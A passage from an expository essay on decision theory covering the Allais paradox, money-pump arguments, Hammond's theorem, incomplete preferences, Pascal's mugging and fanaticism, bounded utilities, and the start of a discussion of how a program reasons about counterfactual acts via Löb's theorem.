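Many people prefer L1 to L2 but L4 to L3. No choice of utilities makes these preferences fit expected utility. L1 and L2 have the same prize in the 89% column, as do L3 and L4, and independence requires the agent to ignore that column when comparing them.

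Buchak thinks the pattern can be rational. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility, starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p). Here p is the chance of getting at least that better outcome, and r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the rule gives expected utility. The last column uses r(p) = p², which suits a cautious agent. For L2 the calculation is 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so the agent takes L1.

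The first choice can be spread over time. The agent has an 89% chance of simply getting $1 million. Otherwise it must choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Planning to take the certain million amounts to L1 and planning to gamble amounts to L2, so the agent plans to take the million. If the 11% event happens, the million is still worth 1, but the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. An agent that applies its rule again at that point will gamble, contrary to its plan.

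The reversal comes from how the rule treats ranks. In advance, the gamble would add a 1% chance of nothing to an otherwise certain million, which the agent counts as a loss of almost 0.02. The 10% chance of the larger prize counts as a gain of only 0.01. Once the 89% branch is ruled out, the larger prize is very likely and gets most of the weight. If the 89% branch had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to gamble and then done so. The same options remain after the 11% event in both trees, but the plans differ. Anyone with Allais's preferences who judges those options the same way each time must therefore abandon one of the plans.

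### Hammond's theorem

How much consistency can one ask for before expected utility is the only rule left? The economist Peter Hammond answered this in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988). His theorem concerns a rule that marks one or more options as acceptable at every choice point of every tree. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, published an AI-written summary of the result, which Hammond called very good. It lists five premises:

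- Consequentialism: if two trees put the same consequences within reach, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, whatever shape the trees have.
- Consistency: what is acceptable at a choice point is what would be acceptable if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every finite tree that one could build from the given consequences.
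- Continuity: a small change in the odds does not abruptly make an acceptable option unacceptable.
- State-independence: if the state of the world makes no difference to what the agent receives, it makes no difference to the choice.

The first three hold if and only if the agent's behaviour fits complete and transitive rankings that obey independence and a weak condition related to it. Adding continuity yields expected utility. Adding state-independence yields a single utility function and the agent's own probabilities for the states, if every state allows the same consequences and the agent ranks at least three of those consequences differently.

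Consistency and consequentialism together imply Independence. Suppose that in a decision tree, chance leads with probability p to a choice between A and B, and otherwise to C. By consistency, an agent who reaches that choice must choose as it would if C had never been possible. By consequentialism, the tree must lead to the same result as a single choice between two lotteries, "A with probability p, otherwise C" and "B with probability p, otherwise C". So the agent must rank the lotteries as it ranks A and B.

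The agent in the Allais tree satisfies the consistency premise but violates consequentialism. It picks L1 when it has to settle everything at once, but ends up with L2 when the same choice comes later. Consequentialism is more demanding than its name suggests, because the description of the consequences must include anything the agent may care about, even regret. The theorem doesn't show that violating a premise harms the agent.

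### Paying to be left alone

Money pumps are meant to show the harm. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off whatever happens. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) introduces the idea with a job candidate in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. A dean charges $20 for each swap to a preferred post, so after three swaps the candidate has the original contract again and has lost $60.

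A candidate who knew all three offers in advance would stop after the first. Gustafsson therefore redesigns the scheme so that foreseeing the offers leads the candidate to pay. The dean first offers to go away for $20. If the candidate declines, he will offer to swap the full professorship for the associate post, and if the candidate declines that too, for the assistant post. The candidate would accept the last offer, so the second is a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and the candidate would take associate. The first is then a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, so the candidate pays to keep a job they already have.

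Gustafsson's pump for violations of independence works the same way, and the agent from the Allais tree falls for it:

1. The agent holds a ticket that pays $1 million whatever happens. An exploiter offers to go away for $1,000.
2. If the agent declines, the exploiter waits to see whether an event with an 11% chance occurs. If it does, he offers to swap the million for the gamble on $5 million.
3. The agent foresees that it would accept the swap, since it would then value the gamble at 1.65 and the million at 1.
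4. Declining the first offer therefore amounts to holding L2, worth 0.9901. Paying leaves a certain $999,000, worth about 0.999. The agent pays.

It could have kept the full million by declining both offers, so it has lost $1,000 in every case. On this scale it would have paid up to about $9,900.

People with Allais's preferences need not rank the gamble above the million, so Gustafsson has another pump for them. The agent holds a ticket that gives L3 if a coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After the toss, the exploiter will offer to replace L3 with L4, or L2 with L1, for $2. The agent would accept either offer. But an even chance of L4 or L1 gives the same odds of each prize as an even chance of L3 or L2, namely 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. Before the toss, the agent sees that the swaps would cost $2 without improving those odds, so it pays $1 in advance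 to avoid them.

These arguments depend on assumptions about rationality. Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could keep for free, and that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to do so in even one possible situation, however unlikely. He also assumes separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what can still happen. His argument for the full independence axiom also assumes completeness, transitivity and a principle about better prizes. For continuity, he has only what he calls almost a money-pump argument, in which the exploiter runs a tiny risk of having to deliver something.

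### What the escapes cost

The philosopher Edward McClennen rejects separability. Under resolute choice, which he set out in 1990, an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even where it would otherwise choose differently. With the ticket, declining both offers scores 1 and paying scores 0.999, so a resolute agent declines both and keeps its million. If it scores whole plans by a rule that always favours a plan that pays more in every case, it can never carry out one that loses for certain. The guarantee covers only offers that it foresaw. (Updateless choice gives the same behaviour here.)

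Gustafsson examines six accounts of what it is to be resolute and rejects them all. If the agent still prefers the gamble when the time comes, and its preferences already reflect everything it cares about, then sticking to the plan means choosing what it likes less. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it avoids the money pump only by giving up the preferences being criticised. If adopting the plan removes its ability to deviate, as when Odysseus had himself tied to the mast, then it has an option that the original decision tree did not contain. An exploiter could bring back the money pump by making that option expensive. Finally, the agent might value keeping to its plans for their own sake, but Gustafsson sees no reason to value this once the reasons for the plan no longer apply.

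The economist Mark Machina gives an example in favour of letting the past count. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either outright. Once the coin favours Abigail, the mother wants her to have the treat, although before the toss she did not prefer Abigail to Benjamin. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that getting a treat fairly is a different outcome from getting it unfairly. This seems right about the mother, but it leaves open which other facts about the past may count as part of an outcome.

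His objections apply most strongly to someone who deliberates again at every step. A programmer can write an agent that scores plans once, stores the best one and carries it out. That agent keeps its million, whether or not its last act counts as rational.

Sophisticated choice, which the economist Robert Strotz described in 1956, keeps separability. The agent predicts its later choices and picks the best of the plans it will actually carry out. This protects it against the dean's original scheme but not against the redesigned ones. It pays the exploiter $1,000 because it predicts its later choices accurately.

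Another solution restricts what the agent may believe. It applies to agents under Knightian uncertainty who hold a set of probability distributions and judge each plan by its lowest expected utility across the set. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn shows how such an agent's plan and later choice can conflict. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent wins $100 if the ball drawn is yellow. Otherwise, the agent learns that it isn't yellow and bets on red or black, again for $100. A plan to bet on black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportions, so it is worth $66.67. A plan to bet on red could have a probability of winning as low as 1/3, so it is worth $33.33, and the agent plans to bet on black. On learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent updates every distribution in the set. The probability of red is now at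 least 1/3, but the probability of black could be zero, so the agent switches to red.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proved in 2003 that this rule is dynamically consistent if the set is "rectangular". A set is rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for what the agent will learn with another member's probabilities given what it learns always yields a member of the set. Backward solving then works. In the urn, the chance of "not yellow" and the chance of red given "not yellow" can each lie anywhere from 1/3 to 1. A rectangular set must include every combination of the two, so the chance of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. The agent now plans red and sticks to it, but it has to discard the one thing it knew for certain, that a third of the balls are red. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep the original set and let the method of updating depend on the choice problem, which gives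 up Hammond's consistency premise.

### When is it better not to look?

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser never loses, on average, by looking at free evidence before it chooses. In symbols:

the sum, over everything E it might learn, of P(E) × (the best EU available given E) ≥ the best EU available without looking

The agent could always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done without it, which would make the two sides equal. Anything it does differently after an observation can only raise the left side. Suppose a climb is worth 10 in good weather and −20 in bad, staying home is worth 0, and the chance of good weather is 60%. Without a forecast, climbing has an expected value of −2, so the climber stays home. With a perfect forecast, the climber goes only on good days, and the expected value is 6.

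The proof assumes that the possible observations exclude one another and cover every case, and that the agent updates on them by Bayes' rule. It also assumes that every act remains available after looking, and that the agent is free to act differently after different observations. Finally, looking must not itself change anything that affects the payoff. Alice's card game breaks this last condition because Bob's estimate depends on how Alice would act on what she sees. As a result, she does better not to look if she decides on the spot.

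Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that the guarantee also depends on independence. An agent whose preferences violate independence, and who has not committed itself to a plan, may prefer not to receive some free information. In the Allais tree, for example, an agent that must choose before hearing whether the 11% event has happened takes the million and values its position at 1. If it hears first, it will gamble whenever the event has happened, so its position is worth 0.9901 from the start. It would therefore pay not to hear. A resolute agent has no reason to do so, since it can hear first and still take the million.

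Michael Nielsen proved in 2024 that, for a class of expected-utility theories, free information is guaranteed not to have negative value if and only if the agent supposes acts in a particular causal way and learns by Bayes' rule.

### Resolute choice as a program

A program that uses Buchak's rule can't solve decision trees backwards in the usual way. Dynamic programming keeps the best continuation at each choice point and discards the rest. In the Allais tree it keeps the gamble, worth 1.65, and discards the certain million. That rules out the plan worth 1 before the program reaches the start, so it returns the plan worth 0.9901. Scoring every complete plan would find the right answer, but would soon take too long as the tree grew.

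Jaffray's algorithm uses dynamic programming only where it is valid. He treats the agent at each choice point as a separate "self" with its own preferences, and looks for a plan that no other plan beats in every case:

1. Pick several sets of positive weights for the possible ways that chance could turn out, as if they were probabilities.
2. For each set, use ordinary dynamic programming to find the plan with the highest weighted average gain. No other plan can beat it in every case, because such a plan would have a higher average.
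3. Keep only the branches that appear in at least one of these plans.
4. Work backwards through this smaller tree. At each choice point, compare continuations by the agent's real rule, but only those that belong whole to one of the plans from step 2.

The restriction in step 4 is essential. Jaffray first considers a looser arrangement, in which each self promises only to choose acts that appear in some undominated plan. The agent then never pays to return to an earlier position or to avoid information. But it can still combine parts of different undominated plans into a plan that does worse than another in every case, and Jaffray gives an example with eight possible events.

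Under the full procedure, later selves may have to accept something they like much less. Jaffray therefore adds a version in which each self refuses any continuation that falls more than a fixed amount below the best one it knows it could get. This version can end with no plan that every self accepts. The full procedure considers only plans generated by the chosen weights, so it guarantees only an undominated plan, which may not be the one the agent would rank highest at the start. Jaffray describes the steps in enough detail to program but reports no experiments or running times.

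### Options that the agent cannot rank

Completeness requires the agent to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone should have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think that rationality doesn't require such a judgement. Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them, because a small bonus may not settle the choice. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will prefer the apple if it comes with a dollar, but someone who can't compare the two fruits may still be unable to compare the orange with the apple and a dollar.

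This makes a simple exploitation possible. You swap an apple for an orange, then pay $1 to swap back. Neither swap goes against your preferences, but you have lost a dollar. But you might equally have kept the orange, so the exploiter can't rely on the scheme. Gustafsson constructs a stricter one with four offers. You may pay $1 to end the trading and keep your apple. If you refuse, you may pay $2 to do so. If you refuse again, you may swap the apple for an orange, and after that for an orange less $1.

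He again reasons backwards, using the cautious rule that you shouldn't take a path that might end worse than what you can have now and can't end better. At the fourth offer, you might choose the apple, or the orange less $1. At the third, you should take the orange, since waiting might leave you with the orange less $1. At the second, you can't rank the orange against the apple less $2, so you might choose either. At the first, refusing might leave you with the apple less $2 and can't lead to anything you prefer to the apple less $1, so you accept and pay $1 for an apple you already had.

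Writers on AI safety have often concluded from arguments like these that any agent that avoids waste behaves as if it had consistent utilities. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of a hospital administrator, who must trade money for lives at a consistent price or else could have saved more lives with the same money. It presents this result as one of a large family of "coherence theorems" that together support the general conclusion. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes that conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's show which preferences fit expected utility, but they don't show that agents with other preferences will waste anything. Money-pump arguments do support that kind of conclusion, but only under assumptions that might be false.

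In the money-pump argument for completeness, Thornley disputes separability. An agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. In Gustafsson's scheme, an agent that has refused to pay $1 will never pay $2, and one that has refused the orange will never take the orange less $1. It ends up with an apple or an orange and has paid nothing. Gustafsson discusses a similar policy and accepts that it never requires anyone to choose against their preferences. He objects that somebody who departed from it at the last offer would not be irrational, since the orange without the $1 loss would no longer be available. He may be right, but Thornley is disputing a prediction about what advanced AI systems will be like, and an agent that reliably follows the policy avoids the money pump even if it could rationally depart from the policy.

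Some rules for agents with gaps do worse. *Why not subagents* treats such an agent as a committee in which any member can veto a trade, and argues that an agent with no dominated strategy must be maximising a utility function. A committee that holds an apple would veto a swap for an orange, and so miss a later chance to swap the orange for an apple and a dollar. Thornley accepts the example but replies that it counts only against rules that look one trade ahead.

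The rule in Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* compares whole plans. At the start, the agent discards every plan that leads to something it likes less than the result of another available plan. It then picks any remaining plan and carries it out. In Gustafsson's scheme, only plans that end with the full apple or the full orange remain. In the committee's case, the agent can take the orange on the way to the extra dollar.

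A commenter objected that once such an agent has picked its plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete, so the gap in its preferences disappears at the first step. Petersen replies that the gap still affects what the agent may choose. Offered an apple or an orange, it may choose either. Offered an orange or an apple with a dollar, it may again choose either. But it would never choose an apple alone over an apple with a dollar. No complete and transitive ranking permits all three. Hammond's theorem therefore bears on this agent, although it cannot distinguish "equally good" from "not comparable" for a single pair of options. The agent satisfies consequentialism but violates consistency, because what it may do later depends on what it could have had earlier.

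Petersen also considers whether a long series of choices would gradually narrow the options such an agent may pick, an effect he calls trammelling. He argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows the whole decision tree, with or without chance events, and that the effect is limited when the agent meets choices it had not foreseen.

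## What should happen when tiny probabilities carry enormous stakes?

An agent that obeys all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms avoids the money pumps of the last section, but it can still get into trouble if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Their theorem covers lotteries on a finite set of outcomes, one of which must be the best, so it doesn't apply when outcomes keep getting better without end.

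The oldest example is the St Petersburg game, a version of the doubling lottery at the end of the first section. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, so an agent that values every dollar equally prefers the game to any finite sum, although three players in four win $4 or less. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility gives the game a sensible value, since a player who owned nothing else would swap it for any sum above $4. But Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the prizes can grow faster. If each prize has twice the utility of the one before, the game's expected utility is infinite, and such prizes exist whenever utility has no upper limit.

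In Pascal's mugging, which Nick Bostrom published as a dialogue in 2009, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow and use magical powers to reward you. Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day to you, he promises 10¹⁸ happy days, and you put the chance that he is honest at one in 10¹⁵. The expected gain is 1,000 days, so an expected-utility maximiser that values every day equally hands over the wallet. Even if you find bigger promises less believable, he may be able to win you over by promising more. If he multiplies the offer by a million and your trust falls by a factor of a thousand, the expected gain rises to a million days. Unless your trust falls at least as fast as his promises grow, the hypothesis you find least likely will determine what you do.

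Charitable donors face a milder version of this problem. Bostrom has estimated that a future civilisation descended from ours could support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. A project with one chance in 10³⁰ of securing that future would save 10²² lives in expectation, more than any hospital could. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) thinks most people would regard backing such a project as permissible but not rationally required.

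### A sum that never settles

If one far-fetched hypothesis can outweigh all the likelier ones, a still more far-fetched one might outweigh that. Peter de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that for a very general kind of agent there is always another hypothesis that does so. At each step the agent acts and receives a perception. It gives some nonzero probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, for example at least 2⁻ⁱ to the environment that program number i describes. Its utility depends on everything it will ever perceive and has no upper limit. A program can also compute a lower bound on that utility from a finite sequence of perceptions, and there is no limit to how high these bounds can be.

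The proof goes as follows:

1. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before it halts. Short programs can print absurdly large numbers, so B repeatedly overtakes every function that a program can compute.
2. For each program that prints a number, construct a world that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far. From then on, whatever the agent does, this world shows it perceptions worth at least that number.
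3. The probabilities of these worlds shrink no faster than some computable function. So in infinitely many of them, the utility is at least one divided by the probability.
4. Each of those worlds adds at least 1 to the expected utility. The total is therefore infinite or undefined.

The result is the same for every policy, and no finite amount of evidence changes it. If utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. Maximising expected utility then gives no reason to prefer one policy over another.

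De Blanc suggests several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could care about something other than its own perceptions, have a utility function that no program can compute, or rule out some computable worlds. He thinks the simplest may be to bound the utility function, meaning to give it an upper and a lower limit. His earlier paper *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) showed that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded.

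### The devil's 50,000 offers

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the difficulty extends well beyond expected utility. You are on your deathbed, holding a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. That looks like a good trade, so you accept. He keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

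Any theory for ranking gambles must therefore have at least one of three features:

- It is reckless. For any sure payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize at that probability is better.
- It is timid. In some cases, a tiny drop in the probability of a payoff is so bad that no increase in the payoff can make up for it.
- It is intransitive. Some A is better than B, and B better than C, but A is not better than C.

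The proof is just the story told in general terms. If the theory isn't timid, some prize is always large enough to justify the next small drop in probability, and finitely many small drops lead from certainty to any probability above zero. By transitivity, the last ticket beats the first, which is recklessness. (Yudkowsky had given nearly the same argument in an essay called "The Lifespan Dilemma", and credited a comment by Wei Dai.)

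An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Buchak's risk-weighted rule doesn't prevent recklessness. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of only 10⁻¹², but a prize with utility 10¹³ at those odds still beats a sure utility of 1.

### What goes wrong without a limit

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St Petersburg game. Her ticket has no fair price. It is worth more to her than any finite sum, but anything worth more than every finite sum would be better than the ticket, because the ticket is sure to pay a finite sum.

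A man across town offers Lin $100 plus his St Petersburg ticket, which is for a different coin, in exchange for hers. The taxi costs $50, so she goes. On his doorstep she learns that his coin has already been tossed and his ticket pays $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she refuses the trade and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused after any other result too. If she foresees this kind of reversal, she will pay to avoid hearing the result, so Good's guarantee that free information never hurts fails for her.

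Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. It says that if exactly one of a list of possibilities must be true, and you would prefer A to B whichever one you learned was true, you should prefer A to B now, even if the list is infinite. Savage's theory includes the same principle for finite lists, and it is closely related to independence. Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for the finite version, such as avoiding plans that are certain to lose, apply equally to the infinite one. If they are right, someone who accepts independence because of money pumps should reject Lin's preferences too. A resolute Lin could decide to swap and ignore what she hears on the doorstep, but Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up on decision theory for every choice except one.

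Their principle rules out any infinite series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, but it allows infinite value. For example, someone may prefer even the slightest increase in the chance of a trip to the aquarium to any chance of a trip to the park, as long as there is no infinite series of outcomes, each better than the last in this way.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, finds a worse problem if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. The figures here are one instance of his argument. Toss a coin until it lands heads, and let the utilities alternate in sign and triple in size:

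| First heads on toss | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −3 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 9 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −27 | −1.69 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 81 | 2.53 |

If we pair toss 1 with toss 2, toss 3 with toss 4, and so on, each pair is bad on balance, so the lottery seems worse than nothing. If we instead leave toss 1 by itself and pair 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on, toss 1 and each pair are good, so the same lottery seems better than nothing. To avoid the contradiction, an agent with such utilities must deny either that a mixture of bad lotteries is bad or that a mixture of good ones is good.

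Christiano thinks the easiest response is to give up unbounded utilities. But he points out that utilities describe what an agent wants, and an agent that wants ever longer lives for ever more people can't stop wanting this just because it makes the mathematics awkward. He suggests that such an agent should stop ranking probability distributions and represent uncertainty in some other way, though nobody has yet worked out how.

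### Putting a ceiling on utility

Suppose an agent gives x years of happy life a utility of x/(x + 100). It always prefers a longer life to a shorter one, but no life has a utility above 1. It treats the devil's offers like this:

| Trades accepted | Years | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9970 | 0.9064 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9960 | 0.9861 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9950 | 0.9940 |
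| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.9940 | 0.9939 |

The agent accepts five trades and refuses the sixth, and would still refuse it if the devil offered 10⁸⁰ years instead of a million. Larger promises don't help the mugger either, because a promise that the agent believes with probability p can never be worth more than p.

A ceiling on utility makes an agent timid when outcomes are already near it. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss with two options. Under one, heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life and tails an hour of misery. Under the other, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails an hour and one second of misery. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the ceiling, avoiding the extra second of misery matters more to the agent than having 10⁷⁰ times as many happy years. A floor on utility seems even harder to accept, because an agent close to it would hardly care whether torture lasted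 a million years or a billion.

A ceiling on utility can also lead an agent to favour improbable benefits. Imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was happy but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide centuries of horror. If the past was happy, the world's total value is already near the ceiling, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the conspiracy is real, the total is far lower and helping people can add much more. The agent may therefore prefer an act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real to one that helps everyone only if it isn't.

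### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. A few philosophers still defend this rule, but its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and a raffle ticket has one chance in 100,000 of winning a car. If winning the car is a single outcome, the agent considers it. If the car is equally likely to be any of 20 colours and each colour is a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in two million, and the agent ignores them all.

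Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ordering outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a fixed amount of probability at each end, except to break ties. Colours then make no difference. But a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives is worth no more than a chance of saving one life if the first probability is just below the threshold and the second is just above it.

Both versions do badly when small risks add up. Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in a thousand, and someone pays it $1 to accept a one-in-2,000 risk of losing $10,000. It accepts because it treats the dollar as free. Over 10,000 such bets, it collects $10,000 and loses $50,000 on average, and the chance that it ends up worse off is about 96%. The agent also lacks dynamic consistency, because it would have refused the 10,000 bets if it had judged them as a single plan, where the chance of losing at least once is over 99%.

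Another proposal keeps the decision rule but gives hypotheses a lower prior probability the more they put at stake, which can make the expected utility sums converge. Several of Christiano's readers favoured some form of this "leverage penalty". Christiano replies that if one decision could affect an unimaginable number of people, there could equally be a world where that many people all make ordinary decisions much like yours, so the stakes would be just as high without anyone having unusual leverage. A penalty based directly on utility would cover that world too, but it would make the agent's beliefs about the world depend on what it wants.

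### Requiring less

Tarsney replaces expected utility maximisation with a much weaker requirement, under which an agent may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. Option A stochastically dominates option B if A is at least as likely as B to reach every level of payoff, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $20 if a die lands on six dominates one that pays $10 if it lands on one, even though the $10 ticket does better when the die lands on one.

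A rule that only forbids dominated options looks far too permissive. If one option is sure to save one life and another has an even chance of saving a million, neither dominates the other, so the agent could choose either. But an agent that cares about the total amount of good in the universe doesn't know how much there is already. It should compare the totals each option could produce, which are that unknown amount plus whatever the agent adds.

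Take a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or costing one, and compare it with doing nothing. Pick any total T. The gamble helps to reach T if it succeeds and the background would have fallen short by two lives or fewer. It hurts if it fails and the background would have reached T with less than one life to spare. If the background is spread smoothly over thousands of lives, it is about twice as likely to land in the two-life band below T as in the one-life band above it. The gamble therefore raises the chance of reaching every total, which makes it dominant. (The background probabilities must not fall too steeply even at the extremes. A normal distribution fails this test.)

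Suppose one option saves one life for certain and another has a chance p of saving N lives. If the background follows a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical peak with exponentially shrinking tails) with a scale of 1,000 lives, the certain option adds about 1/2,000 to the chance of reaching a total in the middle of the peak. The long shot adds at most p/2 however large N is, so even if N is 10⁵², it can't dominate unless p is at least about one in a thousand. Maximising expected value would mean taking the gamble on a million lives at any probability above one in a million.

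The proposal also handles the St Petersburg game. Adding a dollar to every prize creates a game that dominates the original, though both have infinite expected value.

The threshold changes with the agent's background uncertainty, however. If that uncertainty is on a scale of a billion lives, the threshold drops to about one in a billion, so what the agent must do here depends on how unsure it is about distant galaxies. Tarsney accepts that this seems implausible at first and defends it. An agent that cares only about its own bank balance may have too little background uncertainty for the rule to constrain its choices much. The rule also never forbids giving the mugger your wallet merely because his promise is improbable.

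### The case for fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that we should accept the long shots. Fanaticism is nearly the same as recklessness. In Wilkinson's example, you have $2,000 to give away. Giving it to buy bednets will certainly prevent one death from malaria, while giving it to research on positronium, an exotic form of matter that may fill the distant future, has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the bednets are better, but he distrusts it because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million.

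His positive arguments don't rely on expected value theory. They show what someone who refuses every sufficiently long shot has to accept. Beckstead and Thomas, who also find recklessness troubling, give two of the most forceful examples. The first starts with a machine that has a 10% chance of switching on and saving 1,000 lives. An improved model is just as likely to switch on, and when it does, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of malfunctioning and saving 999. That is plainly better, and the next model saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can hold that this machine is no better than the original, but then it must deny that at least one of the changes was an improvement.

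Their other example concerns lives that nobody can affect. With probability p, n happy people will exist in a distant galaxy whatever you do. You can either create n people here with tiny probability q, in a case where the distant people don't exist, or create N people here with probability p, in the case where they do. Let N be a trillion times n, and p a trillion times q. Creating N people seems overwhelmingly better. But once the distant people are counted, the choice is between n people with probability p + q and n + N people with probability p. Under a timid theory, for some values of n and p, no increase in numbers makes up for that small loss of probability.

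Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may have to study ancient Egypt before they can choose between charities, because their ranking can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians' lives went. Some of them must also decline to rank two options even though they know that learning more would lead them to the same ranking, whatever they learned.

Tarsney (2023) proves in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can refuse all gambles on tiny probabilities of enormous stakes while accepting a minimal dominance principle, avoiding circular preferences, and holding that any outcome could be better or worse. He thinks people who dislike fanaticism should settle for incomplete preferences that permit either choice.

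These arguments are strong where each gamble has finitely many outcomes. The problems Lin raises arise only with infinitely many, so a fanatic could accept the arguments for finite gambles and deny that the same principles hold for infinite ones. That view is coherent, but it gives little help to an agent with de Blanc's prior, for which every decision is an infinite gamble. Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, would set the theory aside in such cases and decide without it, as people did for most of history. A person can do that, but a program needs some other rule to fall back on.

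### What a programmed bound fixes

Capping utility takes one line of code, such as replacing u with u/(u + 100) for utilities that are never negative. Dropping improbable outcomes also takes one line, though the result depends on how the programmer divides up the outcomes. Checking a short list of options for stochastic dominance is easy too, but specifying a background distribution for all the good in the universe is difficult, and the program still needs a way to choose among the remaining options.

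If utility has a ceiling and a floor, every expected utility is finite, whatever the agent believes. The programmer still has to choose these bounds. If the ceiling is high enough for the agent to give proper weight to 10⁵² future lives, the agent is almost as easy to mug as before, but if it is low enough to stop the mugger, the agent is nearly indifferent to most of those lives. Even a finite expected utility may be impossible to calculate in practice.

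There may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, and describes a utility function under which it is always better to act one step later, but a mistake never to act. This can happen even when utilities are bounded between 0 and 1. Suppose pressing a button at step t has utility 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it has utility 0. Whatever step the agent picks, the next one would be better. The paper therefore also requires the utility function to be continuous, which here would mean that pressing the button extremely late is worth almost the same as never pressing it.

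## How can a program work out what would happen if it acted differently?

Even when every expected utility is finite, a program has to know what each act would lead to, including the acts it will not take. This is hard for a program that knows its own code. A deterministic program always gives the same answer to a given problem, so it never takes any of the other acts. In logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false. If the program will turn left, then "if it turns right, it wins a million dollars" is true in this sense, and so is "if it turns right, it loses everything".

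Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the trouble with about the easiest choice there is. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The agent and its world are both short programs, and each can refer to the other's code:

```
agent():
    for a long but limited time, search for proofs of
        "if agent() = 5 then world() = x, and
         if agent() = 10 then world() = y"
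    if a proof turns up with x > y:  return 5
    otherwise:                       return 10

world():
    return agent()
```

The agent searches for proofs in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that is strong enough to prove facts about computer programs. It takes the $5 only if it proves that the $5 is the better choice. If the search goes on for long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

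### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is in fact provable. As an article in Inference explains, Löb's answer was yes, and it followed from something more general. If a sufficiently strong formal system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it proves S. With □S for "S is provable", this becomes:

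□(□S → S) → □S

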